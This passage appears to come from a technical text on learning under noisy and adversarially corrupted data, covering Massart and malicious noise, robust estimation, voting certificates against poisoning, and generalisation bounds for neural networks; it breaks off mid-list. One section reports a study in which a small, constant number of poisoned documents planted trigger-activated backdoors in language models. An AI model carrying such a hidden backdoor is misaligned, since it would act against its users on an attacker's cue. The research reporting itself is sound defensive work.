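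Massart noise is harder to handle than random noise at rate η_b, even though it corrupts no more labels. Chen and colleagues explain that algorithms for random noise are tuned to a fixed rate, so they also correct for noise that isn't there. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019) make this precise in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*. With random noise and some empty space around the target's boundary, a learner can replace the count of disagreements with a convex function, which has only global minima, and use gradient descent to find a good halfspace. With Massart noise, for any convex function the learner chooses, there are distributions on which the function's minimiser does no better than guessing, even if every input lies well away from the target's boundary.

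Their algorithm still uses a convex function, but trusts the result on only part of the data. It scores a candidate plane by charging (1 − λ) times the distance from the plane for each example on the wrong side, and crediting λ times the distance for each example on the right side, where λ is slightly above η_b. If err(x) is the probability that the plane's answer for x disagrees with the label, the expected loss at x is

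(err(x) − λ) × distance of x from the plane.

The target has err(x) = η(x), which is below λ everywhere, so its average loss is negative. The learner can therefore find a plane with negative average loss.

Such a plane can still be a terrible classifier. Take λ = 0.3, with 10% of inputs at distance 1, where the plane is never wrong, and 90% at distance 0.05, where it is wrong 90% of the time. The distant inputs contribute 0.1 × (−0.3) × 1 = −0.030 and the near ones 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.027. The total is negative, although the plane disagrees with 81% of the labels. But the average can be negative only if the plane does well somewhere, and the proof shows that it does well on the inputs beyond some distance. This leads to the following procedure:

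1. Minimise the loss on the examples that have no answer yet.
2. Find the distance beyond which the plane disagrees least with the labels, ignoring distances that leave too few examples. The disagreement rate there is at most η_b + ε.
3. Keep the plane's answers for all inputs beyond that distance and set those inputs aside.
4. Repeat on the rest until less than a fraction ε of the inputs remains.

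The algorithm produces a list of planes, each with a cut-off distance, and a new input gets its label from the first plane that is far enough away. The list's total error, measured against the noisy labels, is at most η_b + ε for every distribution of inputs. If inputs are scaled to length at most 1 and all lie at least γ from the target's boundary, the algorithm needs about 1/(γ³ε⁵) examples. This number is polynomial in 1/γ and 1/ε, but at γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05 it is 3.2 billion before constants and logarithms. Without this margin, the algorithm first removes outliers and rescales the data.

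Chen and colleagues later reached the same error with a single halfspace, and reduced the dependence on ε from 1/ε⁵ to 1/ε³. They also tried their method on UCI Adult, a standard set of census records, after adding noise at different rates to different demographic groups. Extra noise outside a minority group sometimes made off-the-shelf algorithms much less accurate on that group. Their algorithm avoided this and had competitive accuracy overall. The noise was artificial, so the experiment shows that uneven noise can cause this harm, but not how often it does.

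### The gap between the guarantee and the optimum

Suppose 5% of cases are borderline and have a flip rate of 0.3, while the other 95% have correct labels. The target disagrees with 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5% of the labels. The ceiling η_b is 0.3, so the guarantee allows an error of up to 30% plus ε, twenty times the optimum. If fewer than 30% of the labels are positive, a rule that always answers "no" meets that guarantee.

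The guaranteed error depends on the noise rate of the noisiest input, and the optimal error on the average noise rate. With random noise these rates are equal, so the guarantee matches the optimum. When they differ, the algorithm gains slightly, but the proven gain here, with γ = 0.1, is at most about 0.005 percentage points.

Several hardness results suggest that other efficient algorithms can't close the gap either. The earlier ones concern algorithms that use only statistical queries, which include all the known methods for Massart noise. Chen and colleagues proved that no efficient statistical query algorithm can get arbitrarily close to OPT for every distribution. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) showed that these algorithms can't even guarantee an error below a constant multiple of η_b. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces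 with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) raised this limit to η_b itself, even when almost all examples have no noise, as in the borderline example. These proofs need no unproven assumption, but they don't apply to algorithms that look at individual examples, such as the elimination method for parity.

In *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) proved a hardness result that applies to every polynomial-time algorithm, assuming that a problem from cryptography called Learning with Errors is hard. A solver receives pairs (x, y), where x is a random vector of n integers modulo q. Either every y is the inner product of x with a fixed secret vector, plus a small random error, or every y is an unrelated random number. Cryptographers widely believe that telling the two cases apart takes close to exponential time in n.

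The proof converts these pairs into labelled examples. If there is a secret, the labels follow a halfspace with a little Massart noise; otherwise, they are almost independent of the inputs. Running a good learner and testing its rule on fresh examples would therefore show whether there is a secret, since the error would be low only if there were one. It follows that no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error below some constant multiple of η_b, even when OPT shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it leaves open whether some efficient algorithm outside the statistical query model could halve the 30%.

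Guarantees are even weaker under Tsybakov noise. Nasser and Tiegel showed that, unless α is close to 1, no efficient statistical query algorithm can guarantee error below 50% for every distribution. No known type of method therefore gives a useful distribution-free guarantee for learning from the annotator whose accuracy falls to chance on the faintest shadows.

Collecting several labels for each example can reduce these errors. If each example has a flip rate of at most 0.3 and annotators err independently, the majority vote of eleven annotators is wrong at most 7.8% of the time. Balcan and Haghtalab report a scheme that needs fewer labels because it chooses what to ask the crowd as it learns. For any class that is efficiently learnable from clean data, the number of queries is only a constant factor larger than the number of clean examples needed. Extra labels don't help if all annotators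 make the same mistake on the same example.

### Agnostic learning

Massart and Tsybakov noise both assume that a correct rule exists in the class and that the labels usually follow it. In the early 1990s Haussler, and then Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, studied what remains possible without either assumption. In agnostic learning, the pairs (x, y) come from any joint distribution. The learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a rule h with

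Pr[h(x) ≠ y] ≤ opt + ε,

where opt is the lowest such error of any rule in the class.

Disagreement minimisation achieves this with enough data. For the clinic, the bound is 14,000 patients, the same as under the random-noise formula at η_b = 0. For infinite classes, the bound grows as d/ε².

The guarantee is useful only if opt is small. Suppose patients are ill when the level of a substance in their blood is either too low or too high, and a quarter of patients fall into each group. If the class contains only rules with a single cut-off, the best rule identifies one group and misses the other, so opt is 25%. With ε = 0.05, the guarantee allows the learner to err on up to 30% of patients, and more data cannot lower that bound below 25%. A larger class may contain a better rule, but the learner then needs more examples.

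A low value of opt can be equally unhelpful, because the definition measures error against the recorded labels, including the wrong ones. An agnostic learner that reproduced the mistaken "emphysema" labels of ChestX-ray14 would still fully satisfy the guarantee.

For halfspaces, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve even this limited guarantee, under assumptions that vary with the result. Balcan and Haghtalab cite Guruswami and Raghavendra's theorem that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a halfspace with error noticeably below 50%, even when some halfspace is almost perfect. That theorem applies only to learners that must return a halfspace. In 2016 Daniely reached a similar conclusion for learners that can return any kind of rule, assuming that no efficient algorithm can certify that random systems of XOR constraints are far from satisfiable. In 2022 Tiegel showed that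 doing even slightly better than guessing is hard if a certain problem on lattices is hard in the worst case. Lattices are regular grids of points used in much recent cryptography.

The exception is very light noise. If opt is well below ε/d, a moderately large sample has a fair chance of containing no label errors. The learner can draw many samples, fit each one perfectly with a halfspace where possible, and keep the halfspace that does best on fresh data. With 100 features and ε = 0.05, opt must be below about 0.05%, and few real datasets would be that clean.

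### What assumptions about the inputs buy

In all these hardness results, an opponent can choose the distribution of inputs. Much more is possible if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or, more generally, a log-concave one. Log-concave distributions have a single peak and tails that fall off at least exponentially. The labels may still be arbitrary.

Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio used it to learn halfspaces agnostically. A halfspace's answer jumps from −1 to +1 at its boundary, and no polynomial of low degree follows such a jump closely everywhere. Under a log-concave distribution, though, a polynomial needs to be close only on average, and it can afford to be far off where inputs are rare. Their method, polynomial regression, has three steps:

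1. Replace each input with the list of all products of up to k of its features.
2. Find the polynomial p with the smallest average |p(x) − y|, which is a linear programme.
3. Answer +1 where p(x) exceeds a threshold and −1 elsewhere, choosing the threshold between −1 and 1 that gives the fewest errors.

Step 3 works because a threshold picked at random from that interval causes an error only if it falls between p(x) and y, which happens with probability at most |p(x) − y|/2. The best threshold does at least as well as a random one does on average. If some polynomial of degree k is close to the best halfspace on average, the resulting rule has an error near opt.

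The degree k depends on ε but not on the number of features, so for any fixed ε the running time is polynomial in the number of features, though still enormous. With 100 features there are about 4.6 million products of degree up to 4, and about 47 trillion of degree up to 10. The known bound on k for Gaussian inputs is of order 1/ε², which is 400 at ε = 0.05, before constant factors.

Algorithms that only guarantee an error within a constant multiple of opt are much faster. Awasthi, Balcan and Long start with a rough halfspace and use only the inputs in a narrow band around its boundary, where most of its disagreements with the best halfspace lie. They fit a better halfspace inside the band, which halves the angle to the best one, then repeat with a band half as wide. An adversary who controls a fraction opt of the labels can place all the corrupted labels in the band. Once the band holds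 only a few times opt of the inputs, these labels may dominate it, so the procedure has to stop. The final error is therefore proportional to opt rather than within any chosen ε of it.

With Massart noise the adversary can't concentrate the errors in this way, because on average at most a fraction η_b of the labels in any band are wrong. The learner can therefore keep narrowing the band until its error is within ε of OPT. In the example with borderline cases, this would bring the guaranteed error from 30% down to nearly 1.5%. The original analysis required η_b to be around 10⁻⁶. A later version first cleans the labels in each band by polynomial regression and handles any constant η_b below 1/2, but its running time grows very quickly as η_b approaches 1/2.

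### Rare classes and smoothed benchmarks

Many of the fast algorithms assume that the target's boundary passes through the centre of the distribution, so that half of the inputs are positive, but most diseases are much rarer than that. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known results for Gaussian inputs. Centred halfspaces with Massart noise can be learned in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. For halfspaces in any position, the best known algorithm takes time d^(O(log(1/ε))), and there is a matching lower bound for statistical query algorithms. The paper adds a learner for the general case that also checks its assumptions on the data, but takes somewhat longer.

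Mazumdar and colleagues show that the kind of noise can matter more than its amount. They find the direction of a shifted halfspace by averaging the inputs that carry the rarer label. With clean labels, these inputs all lie beyond the boundary, far from the centre, so their average points in the halfspace's direction. If the rare class makes up 1% of inputs and random classification noise flips 10% of all labels, then 0.9% of inputs carry the rarer label correctly and 9.9% carry it wrongly. Only about one in twelve of the averaged inputs belongs to the rare class, and the rest come mostly from the middle of the distribution and carry little information about the direction.

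If the errors are concentrated near the boundary, the wrongly labelled inputs also lie in the right direction and reinforce the average. About d/p examples are then provably enough to find the direction, where p is the share of the rare class. This matches the rate without noise, up to logarithmic factors. The flip rate may reach 1/2 at the boundary as long as it falls steadily with distance, even if slowly. In this setting, it is therefore easier to learn from an annotator who guesses on borderline cases than from a clerk who mistypes labels at random, even though the distribution-free theory gives no useful guarantee for the annotator's errors.

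Another approach accepts a weaker guarantee rather than making a stronger assumption. In smoothed agnostic learning, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues introduced in 2024, the learner's error is compared with the best rule's error after a small random change to each input. The learner itself still works with unchanged inputs. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Kou and Meka, 2025) extends the idea from Gaussian perturbations to yes-or-no features, each of which flips with probability σ. With 100 findings and σ = 0.01, one finding changes per patient on average. The smoothed benchmark is close to opt if the best halfspace gives nearly the same answers after such changes, but it is higher, and the guarantee weaker, if those answers often depend on a single finding.

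In return, the features may depend on each other in complicated ways, as long as the distribution's tails fall off fast enough. Earlier agnostic results for yes-or-no features mostly required independent features or symmetric distributions, and medical findings rarely meet either condition. The number of examples required is n raised to a power polynomial in 1/(σε), so the result shows that learning is possible in principle but doesn't offer a practical method.

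### The objection that real data are not Gaussian

Hospital data break these assumptions. Images from two scanners with different settings can form two clusters, but a log-concave distribution has only one peak. Laboratory values often have long tails, and yes-or-no findings aren't Gaussian, so the theorems about Gaussian inputs don't cover them.

The usual reply is that the distribution-free hardness results depend on data at least as unrealistic. In the cryptographic proof, the inputs start as Gaussian in every direction except a secret one, along which they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers. The proof then expands them into long lists of products. If Learning with Errors is as hard as assumed, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting labels from labels unrelated to the inputs. A practitioner with such a dataset would probably conclude that its features were useless. Balcan and Haghtalab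 likewise argue that everyday applications rarely resemble the worst cases of agnostic learning.

The reply is a good reason not to read the hardness results as forecasts about X-rays, but it doesn't provide a guarantee for X-rays. A guarantee would require a condition that real data satisfy and that is strong enough for an efficient algorithm to work. The smoothed results come closest to using a condition that real data satisfy, but their algorithms still take far too long to run.

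Users can also check a rule after training, because the inequality for Massart noise holds for any rule and any distribution of inputs. It implies that the true error is at most the disagreement rate divided by 1 − 2η_b. Suppose a heuristic method returns a rule that disagrees with 2% of 10,000 independent test labels, and η_b is 0.3. Allowing 1.4 percentage points for sampling error, the rule's true error is at most 3.4/0.4 = 8.5%, far below the 30% that the distribution-free algorithm guarantees in advance. The hardness results mean that no efficient method is guaranteed to find such a rule on every dataset, but users can still recognise one when a method finds it. The calculation requires a trustworthy value of η_b, which can't be determined from noisy labels alone.

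## Outliers and malicious corruption

In the noise models so far, every input is drawn from D and only its label can be wrong. Real archives also contain inputs that were not drawn from D. A failing scanner may save a blank image, and anyone who can upload files to a shared collection can add images of patients who never existed.

Valiant proposed a model for such faults in 1985, and Kearns and Li later worked out its limits. In this model, called malicious noise, an adversary independently gets to replace each example with probability η. It can supply any input with any label, and it knows the target, the distribution and everything the learner has received so far. The remaining examples are honest.

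Nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, gives the adversary more power than malicious noise does. The adversary sees the whole clean sample of n examples, then picks about ηn of them and replaces each with an arbitrary example. It can therefore remove exactly the examples that would have led the learner to the right answer, whereas malicious noise replaces examples chosen at random.

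### The Kearns–Li limit

Under malicious noise, no amount of data can bring the error below a certain level. The proof needs only two inputs, u and v, and two rules that agree on u and disagree on v. Diochnos gives a version that starts from the error ε the user will tolerate.

1. Let D produce u with probability 1 − ε and v with probability ε. A learned rule that is wrong on v then has a true error of at least ε.
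2. Whenever the coin lands heads, the adversary supplies v with the wrong label.
3. The learner therefore sees v with the correct label at rate (1 − η)ε and with the wrong label at rate η. All the other examples are u with its correct label.
4. If η = ε/(1 + ε), the two rates for v are equal.

At ε = 0.05, this happens when η is 4.8%. The learner then sees v labelled "yes" in 4.8% of examples and "no" in another 4.8%, whichever of the two rules is the target. Since the data look the same in both cases, a learner that labels v correctly with probability 95% under the first rule labels it incorrectly with probability 95% under the second. At higher noise rates, the adversary can use the same strategy and supply honest examples on its surplus turns.

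Random label flips are harmless in this example at any rate below 1/2. At a rate of 4.8%, only 4.8% of the copies of v have the wrong label, so the majority label is correct. The malicious adversary succeeds because it can add new copies of v. Diochnos's theorem applies to every class with two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another, which includes nearly every class of interest.

Malicious noise at rate η forces an error of at least η/(1 − η). This is 5.3% at η = 0.05 and 25% at η = 0.2, whereas with 20% random flips the error can be made as small as the user likes, given enough data. Disagreement minimisation comes close to the limit for malicious noise, which settles how accurate learners that return a fixed rule can be.

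A rule that tosses a coin on v does better, because it is wrong there half the time whichever rule is the target. Its error in the example is 2.5%. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 1999 that no learner can guarantee an error below half of η/(1 − η), even with coin tosses, but with a reasonable number of examples their method reached only 6/7 of η/(1 − η). *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives a learner that comes within ε of that lower bound, using on the order of d/ε² examples for a class of VC dimension d. The learner runs disagreement minimisation about 1/ε times, and its final rule mixes majority votes, each among at most seven rules of the class.

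Blanc also points out that the higher limit for fixed rules depends on a single input that appears often. If no input is common, a learner can toss the coin once for each input in advance and keep the results as a fixed rule with nearly the same error. Exact copies of an X-ray are rare, so the two-point proof probably overstates how much a malicious adversary can harm a fixed rule for X-rays.

### Corruption at chosen points

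Diochnos's attack on rules that depend only on how many features are present shows how much an attacker gains by choosing which points to corrupt. Suppose the clinic with 20 findings uses such rules, and every finding occurs in half of the patients, independently of the others. Then 5.2% of patients have exactly five or six findings. Because the learned rule follows the majority label for each count, an attacker who flips just over half of the labels in each of these two groups makes the rule wrong for every patient in them. The resulting error is about twice the 2.6% of labels that the attacker changes.

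The attack works only because the attacker chooses which patients' labels to flip. If the attacker had been given a random 2.6% of the labels instead, it could have flipped only about one label in 39 among the patients with five or six findings, and no majority would have changed.

Bshouty and colleagues proved that the factor of two is general. Under nasty noise at rate η, no learner that returns a fixed rule can guarantee an error below 2η, and disagreement minimisation approaches that figure. Blanc found the best possible errors for rules that may toss coins. They depend on whether the learner knows the distribution of inputs, for which a large, trustworthy collection of unlabelled inputs is a sufficient substitute. At η = 0.05, with unlimited data, the best guarantees are:

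| Kind of corruption | Fixed rule | Rule that may toss coins |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Nasty noise, any distribution of inputs | 10% | 7.5% |
| Nasty noise, known distribution of inputs | 10% | 5% |

These figures don't account for computing time. An efficient algorithm that withstands malicious noise might fail completely under nasty noise, but for decades nobody examined whether this could happen. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that it depends on what the learner must handle.

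Malicious and nasty noise are essentially equivalent for distribution-free learning. If an efficient algorithm learns a class with error τ under malicious noise at rate η, another efficient algorithm learns it under nasty noise at the same rate with error about τ(1 − η) + η. The nasty adversary's main advantage is that it can delete honest examples. But deleting examples of some kind has the same effect as making that kind rarer in the distribution D, and a distribution-free learner already has to succeed for every D.

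That argument fails when the learner only has to succeed for one distribution. Most of cryptography relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they exist, then for any factor r, there is a class that an efficient algorithm can learn under malicious noise at some rate η, while no efficient algorithm can reach even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

In the class used to prove this, every rule contains a secret key. On some inputs the labels contain an encoded copy of the key, and on the rest they look random to anyone without it. A malicious adversary cannot remove the honest examples of an encoded bit, so it can only add examples that contradict them. The learner can detect the contradiction and treat the bit as missing, and the code allows the key to be recovered even when many bits are missing. A nasty adversary can replace the honest examples,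 so the learner reads the wrong bit and sees no contradiction. Because the encoded keys are mostly zeros, the nasty adversary can corrupt enough examples to turn every 1 into a 0, and the learner then sees the same string of zeros for every key.

Blanc and colleagues call this class artificial and ask whether any natural class behaves the same way. They also identify a large group of algorithms for which the gap is small, those that ignore contradictory examples. The output of such an algorithm does not change if someone adds the same input twice, once with each label. A malicious adversary can then imitate a nasty one by using two corrupted examples for each replacement, one to cancel an honest example and another to take its place. Therefore, if an algorithm of this kind tolerates malicious noise at rate η, it yields one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2.

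Nasty noise also undermines a common use of held-out data. Practitioners often train a learner several times on separate portions of the data and keep the rule that does best on a held-out portion, which makes the learner more reliable. An adversary who has seen all the data can coordinate its changes across the portions. Blanc and colleagues give an example in which this procedure fails, and they replace it with a more complicated one that provably works. The problem does not arise if the user has a test set that the attacker could neither see nor change.

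### Averages in many dimensions

Many learning methods rely on averages, which a single outlier can ruin. If a clerk enters one of a thousand blood readings of 5 as 5,000, the average rises from 5 to almost 10, while the median stays at 5.

The median works less well when each example has many features. Suppose the honest data has 10,000 independent features, each Gaussian with standard deviation 1. A typical honest point is then about √10,000 = 100 units from the true mean. An adversary who controls 5% of the points can put them all at one location 100 units from the mean. None is unusually far away, so filtering by distance would not remove them, but together they move the average by 5 units. Taking the median of each feature separately doesn't help. The same adversary can shift each median by about 0.066, and over 10,000 features these shifts combine to give a distance of 6.6 units. Both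 errors grow with the square root of the number of features.

*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) traces the efficient algorithms for robust estimation in many dimensions to two 2016 papers, one by Diakonikolas and colleagues and one by Lai and colleagues. One such algorithm, the filter, uses the fact that corrupted points can move the mean far only if they shift it in a common direction, which increases the variance of the data in that direction. In the example, the variance along the line towards the planted points rises from 1 to about 476.

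Let σ² be a known upper bound on the variance of the honest points in any direction. A simple version of the filter works as follows:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the points that remain.
2. Find the direction in which these points vary most, and call the variance in that direction λ.
3. If λ is below a fixed multiple of σ², such as 4σ², return the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
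5. Delete points at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores, and go back to step 1.

Stopping at step 3 is safe because of a short calculation. Suppose a fraction η of the remaining points are corrupted and shift the mean by s. Their own average must then be s/η away from the average of the honest points. A gap of that size between the two groups adds η(1 − η)(s/η)², or s²(1 − η)/η, to the variance in that direction. The total variance there is at most λ, so

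s ≤ √(λη/(1 − η)).

With η = 0.05, σ = 1 and λ = 4, the shift is at most 0.46, for ten features or ten million.

Step 5 also deletes some honest points. But if λ is large compared with σ² and η is small, the corrupted points account for more than half of the total score, so each round deletes more corrupted points than honest ones in expectation. Over the whole run, the expected number of honest points deleted is therefore at most the number of corrupted points. Losing that many shifts the honest mean by an amount of order σ√η, by the same calculation as before. The total error is a constant times σ√η, regardless of the number of features.

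No method can do much better when the only assumption about the honest data is a bound on their variance. The honest distribution could have 5% of its points in a cluster 4.5σ away from the rest, which moves its mean by 0.22σ. An adversary who can replace 5% of the points can remove this cluster, and the learner cannot tell whether it existed. Gaussian data would not contain such a cluster, and more refined filters then achieve an error nearly proportional to η.

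The guarantee also requires the corrupted share to be a small constant, well below 1/2 for the argument above. The number of points must grow roughly in proportion to the number of features, because otherwise the measured covariance of the honest points may be far from the true one. The bound on the variance may be the hardest condition to meet in a hospital. If a tenth of the images come from a second scanner with different settings, they form a cluster of honest points, and the filter would delete them as outliers if σ² were set too low.

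Lechner and colleagues describe a family of distributions that a learner can estimate from clean data, and also when an adversary adds outliers without having seen the sample. They show that if the adversary sees the sample first, no learner can keep its error within any constant multiple of the corrupted share of the data. The family is contrived and needs an infinite set of possible inputs. For finite sets, Blanc and Valiant show that drawing a larger sample and using a random subset of it removes most of the adversary's advantage from seeing the data.

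### Votes among separately trained models

An attacker may want to cause errors on specific inputs rather than raise the average error. For example, a company might want a spam filter to accept its own messages, or a review site to approve one product. A limit on the average error gives little protection against such attacks, because a rule with 1% error can still be wrong on the inputs the attacker chose.

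Levine and Feizi (2021) proposed a defence that covers individual predictions. As Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, the defence divides the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote. A corrupted example can affect only the model trained on its part, so it can change at most one vote.

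Suppose 101 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on an X-ray, with 70 for "pneumonia" and 31 against. If an attacker changes 19 votes, "pneumonia" still wins 51 to 50, but changing 20 would reverse the result. Adding or removing a training image affects only one part, so the prediction is certified against up to 19 additions or removals. Replacing an image can affect two parts, the one that loses the old image and the one that gains the new, so the certificate covers only nine replacements. Each image must also be assigned to a part based only on its own content, for example through a code computed from its pixels. If the parts were consecutive blocks of a list, inserting one image near the start would push another across every later boundary and change the training data of nearly every model.

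This certificate requires no assumption about the distribution, the hypothesis class or the honest labels, and it works with any training method. However, each model trains on little data. With 101 parts, each would train on about 1,110 of the 112,120 images in ChestX-ray14. Using more parts adds votes, but the individual models get worse and their votes become more evenly split.

Balcan and colleagues object that such a certificate shows only that the prediction is stable. A program that answers "no pneumonia" for everyone has a perfect certificate, since no change to the training data affects it. They propose a stronger certificate that guarantees the answer is correct if the target belongs to the hypothesis class and the attacker has corrupted at most a stated fraction of the sample.

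To obtain it, the learner runs disagreement minimisation twice for each new patient, requiring the rule to classify the patient as sick the first time and healthy the second. Suppose the sample has 10,000 examples, and the best rule that classifies this patient as sick disagrees with 40 labels, while the best rule that classifies the patient as healthy disagrees with 310. If the patient were healthy, the target rule would disagree with at least 310 labels. Without corruption it would disagree with none, so the attacker would have had to corrupt at least 310 examples. As long as the attacker has corrupted no more than 3% of the sample, "sick" is correct, even if every corrupted example was aimed at this patient.

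Balcan and colleagues also prove that this method is optimal. If two rules fit the data well enough but disagree about a patient, either could be the target, so no learner can certify an answer. But the method needs exact disagreement minimisation, which is infeasible for many classes, and the certificate guarantees nothing if the class doesn't contain the target. The voting certificate is more practical for neural networks trained on X-rays.

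### Fractions and counts

All these results except the voting certificate measure corruption as a fraction of the data. A learner that tolerates 0.1% corruption can withstand 1,000 bad examples in a million, or a million in a billion. So the theorems seem to imply that larger datasets are safer if an attacker can produce only a limited number of examples.

An experiment on language models from October 2025 suggests that the share of training data that is corrupted can be a misleading measure of the threat from poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and the AI company Anthropic planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A small and roughly constant number of malicious documents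 was enough at every model size they tested. Davies and Gal (2025), who worked on the study, note that the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest, so the malicious documents made up a far smaller share of its training data. Anthropic cautions that the backdoors were simple and low-stakes, and that the largest model had only 13 billion parameters. It is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

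The experiment is consistent with the theorems, which bound the average error over inputs drawn from D. Inputs that contain the trigger almost never occur in D, so a model with a backdoor can have a true error close to zero even though the attacker can supply the trigger at any time.

The voting certificate applies to single inputs and states its guarantee as a number of corrupted examples, but it would be hard to use at this scale. It needs at least 2k + 1 models to withstand k added documents, even if all the models agree. For 100 documents, that means 201 models, each trained on less than 0.5% of the text. Language models also write long answers, and two models seldom write the same one, so there may be no majority.

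## What the bounds say about neural networks

Nearly all the theorems on noisy and corrupted data bound the error using a term that grows with the size of the hypothesis class, measured by ln|H| or the VC dimension d. The neural networks that people train on X-rays and text belong to classes so large that this term often exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate.

### Bounds that count parameters

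A neural network computes its answer using many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets them by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections that each reduce the error on some examples. The hypothesis class contains one rule for every setting of the weights. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) proved that, for common kinds of network with W parameters in L layers, the largest VC dimension lies between WL log(W/L) and WL log W, up to constant factors. The largest VC dimension therefore grows at least as fast as the number of parameters.

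With no condition on the labels, the gap between training error and true error can be as large as about √(d/m), where d is the VC dimension and m is the number of training examples. For a network with 10 million parameters and 50,000 training examples, this term is about 14 even if d is only 10 million, so the bound allows the true error to exceed the training error by 1,400 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is correct but rules nothing out. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take a billion examples.

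Much smaller networks have the same problem. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, considered MNIST, which has 55,000 training images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. A first layer of 72 units is enough to make the bounds vacuous, because its 784 × 72 = 56,448 connections to the pixels outnumber the images.

A vacuous bound is not evidence that a network performs badly, because the bound has to cover every rule in the class, including rules that fit the training data and fail everywhere else. Training may never produce such rules, in which case the relevant class would be much smaller than the parameter count suggests.

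### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested that possibility in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, after replacing every training label with a random class. They did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept the training settings they had used for the true labels. The accuracies below are for networks trained without regularisers, the techniques meant to keep a network simple, such as a penalty on large weights.

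| Network and dataset | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Networks trained on random labels fitted the training set almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing on new images (10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet). Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. Networks could also fit labels attached to images of random pixels.

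A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class and the input images has the same value whether Inception is trained on CIFAR-10 with true labels or random ones. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy is 90 points, so the bound has to allow a gap of about 90 points with true labels too. The VC dimension therefore can't explain why the network works. Neither can Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the rules in a class can fit random labels on the given inputs, and which is close to its maximum of 1 for these networks. Uniform stability fails for a similar reason. It limits how much replacing one training example can change the learned rule's loss, but it has to hold for every labelling, so it is the same for true and random labels.

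Even with regularisers, class size does not explain why neural networks generalise. Regularisers raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 85.75% to 89.05%, and on ImageNet the network fitted 91% of the random labels despite a weight penalty and another regulariser. AlexNet with a weight penalty was an exception, and failed to fit random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if training reached only a small, simple part of the class, random labels would have produced a high training error.

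The experiment doesn't contradict any theorem, and it doesn't show that a network memorises true labels the way it must memorise random ones. Two networks with the same number of weights can compute functions of very different complexity. A bound based on the complexity of the function that training found could still be small for true labels and large for random ones.

### Uniform convergence

One refinement is to consider only the networks that training produces from correctly labelled data, and to show that training error is close to true error for all of them at once. Proofs of this form rely on uniform convergence. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) shows that this approach can fail even when it considers only the networks that training actually outputs.

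A simplified version of their linear example shows why. Each input has one signal feature, which always agrees with the label, and many noise features, which are random numbers distributed symmetrically around zero. There are 100 times as many noise features as training examples. The learner multiplies each training input by its label, +1 or −1, and adds up the results. It classifies a new input by the sign of its inner product with this sum.

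The score is the inner product, counted as positive when it points to the correct label and scaled so that the signal contributes 0.5. On a training example, the noise features contribute about 1, because the sum includes that example. On a fresh example, they contribute 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Training examples therefore score about 1.5 and fresh ones about 0.5, which is five standard deviations above zero, so the true error is below one in a million.

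Reversing the sign of every noise feature in the training sample changes the noise's contribution from +1 to −1. The scores fall to about −0.5, and the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed sample was exactly as likely to occur as the original, so a rule produced by training can have 100% error on an ordinary sample even though its true error is nearly zero. Any bound that covers all such rules and all ordinary samples together must therefore allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points between sample error and true error.

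Nagarajan and Kolter give similar examples with neural networks. These examples are all constructed, so they don't prove that uniform convergence fails for networks trained on photographs. But *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) found a related weakness in a range of published bounds, which can fail to reflect that networks generalise better with more training data.

In the linear example, a classifier that used only the signal feature would be just as accurate, and because it would have only one weight, its bound would be excellent. The bounds that succeed for real networks similarly certify a simplified version of the network instead of the original.

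### A price for every rule

The proofs for finite classes divide the permitted failure probability δ equally among the rules. Dividing it unequally gives a bound that can be small even for an enormous class:

1. Before seeing the data, assign every rule h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. This is the prior.
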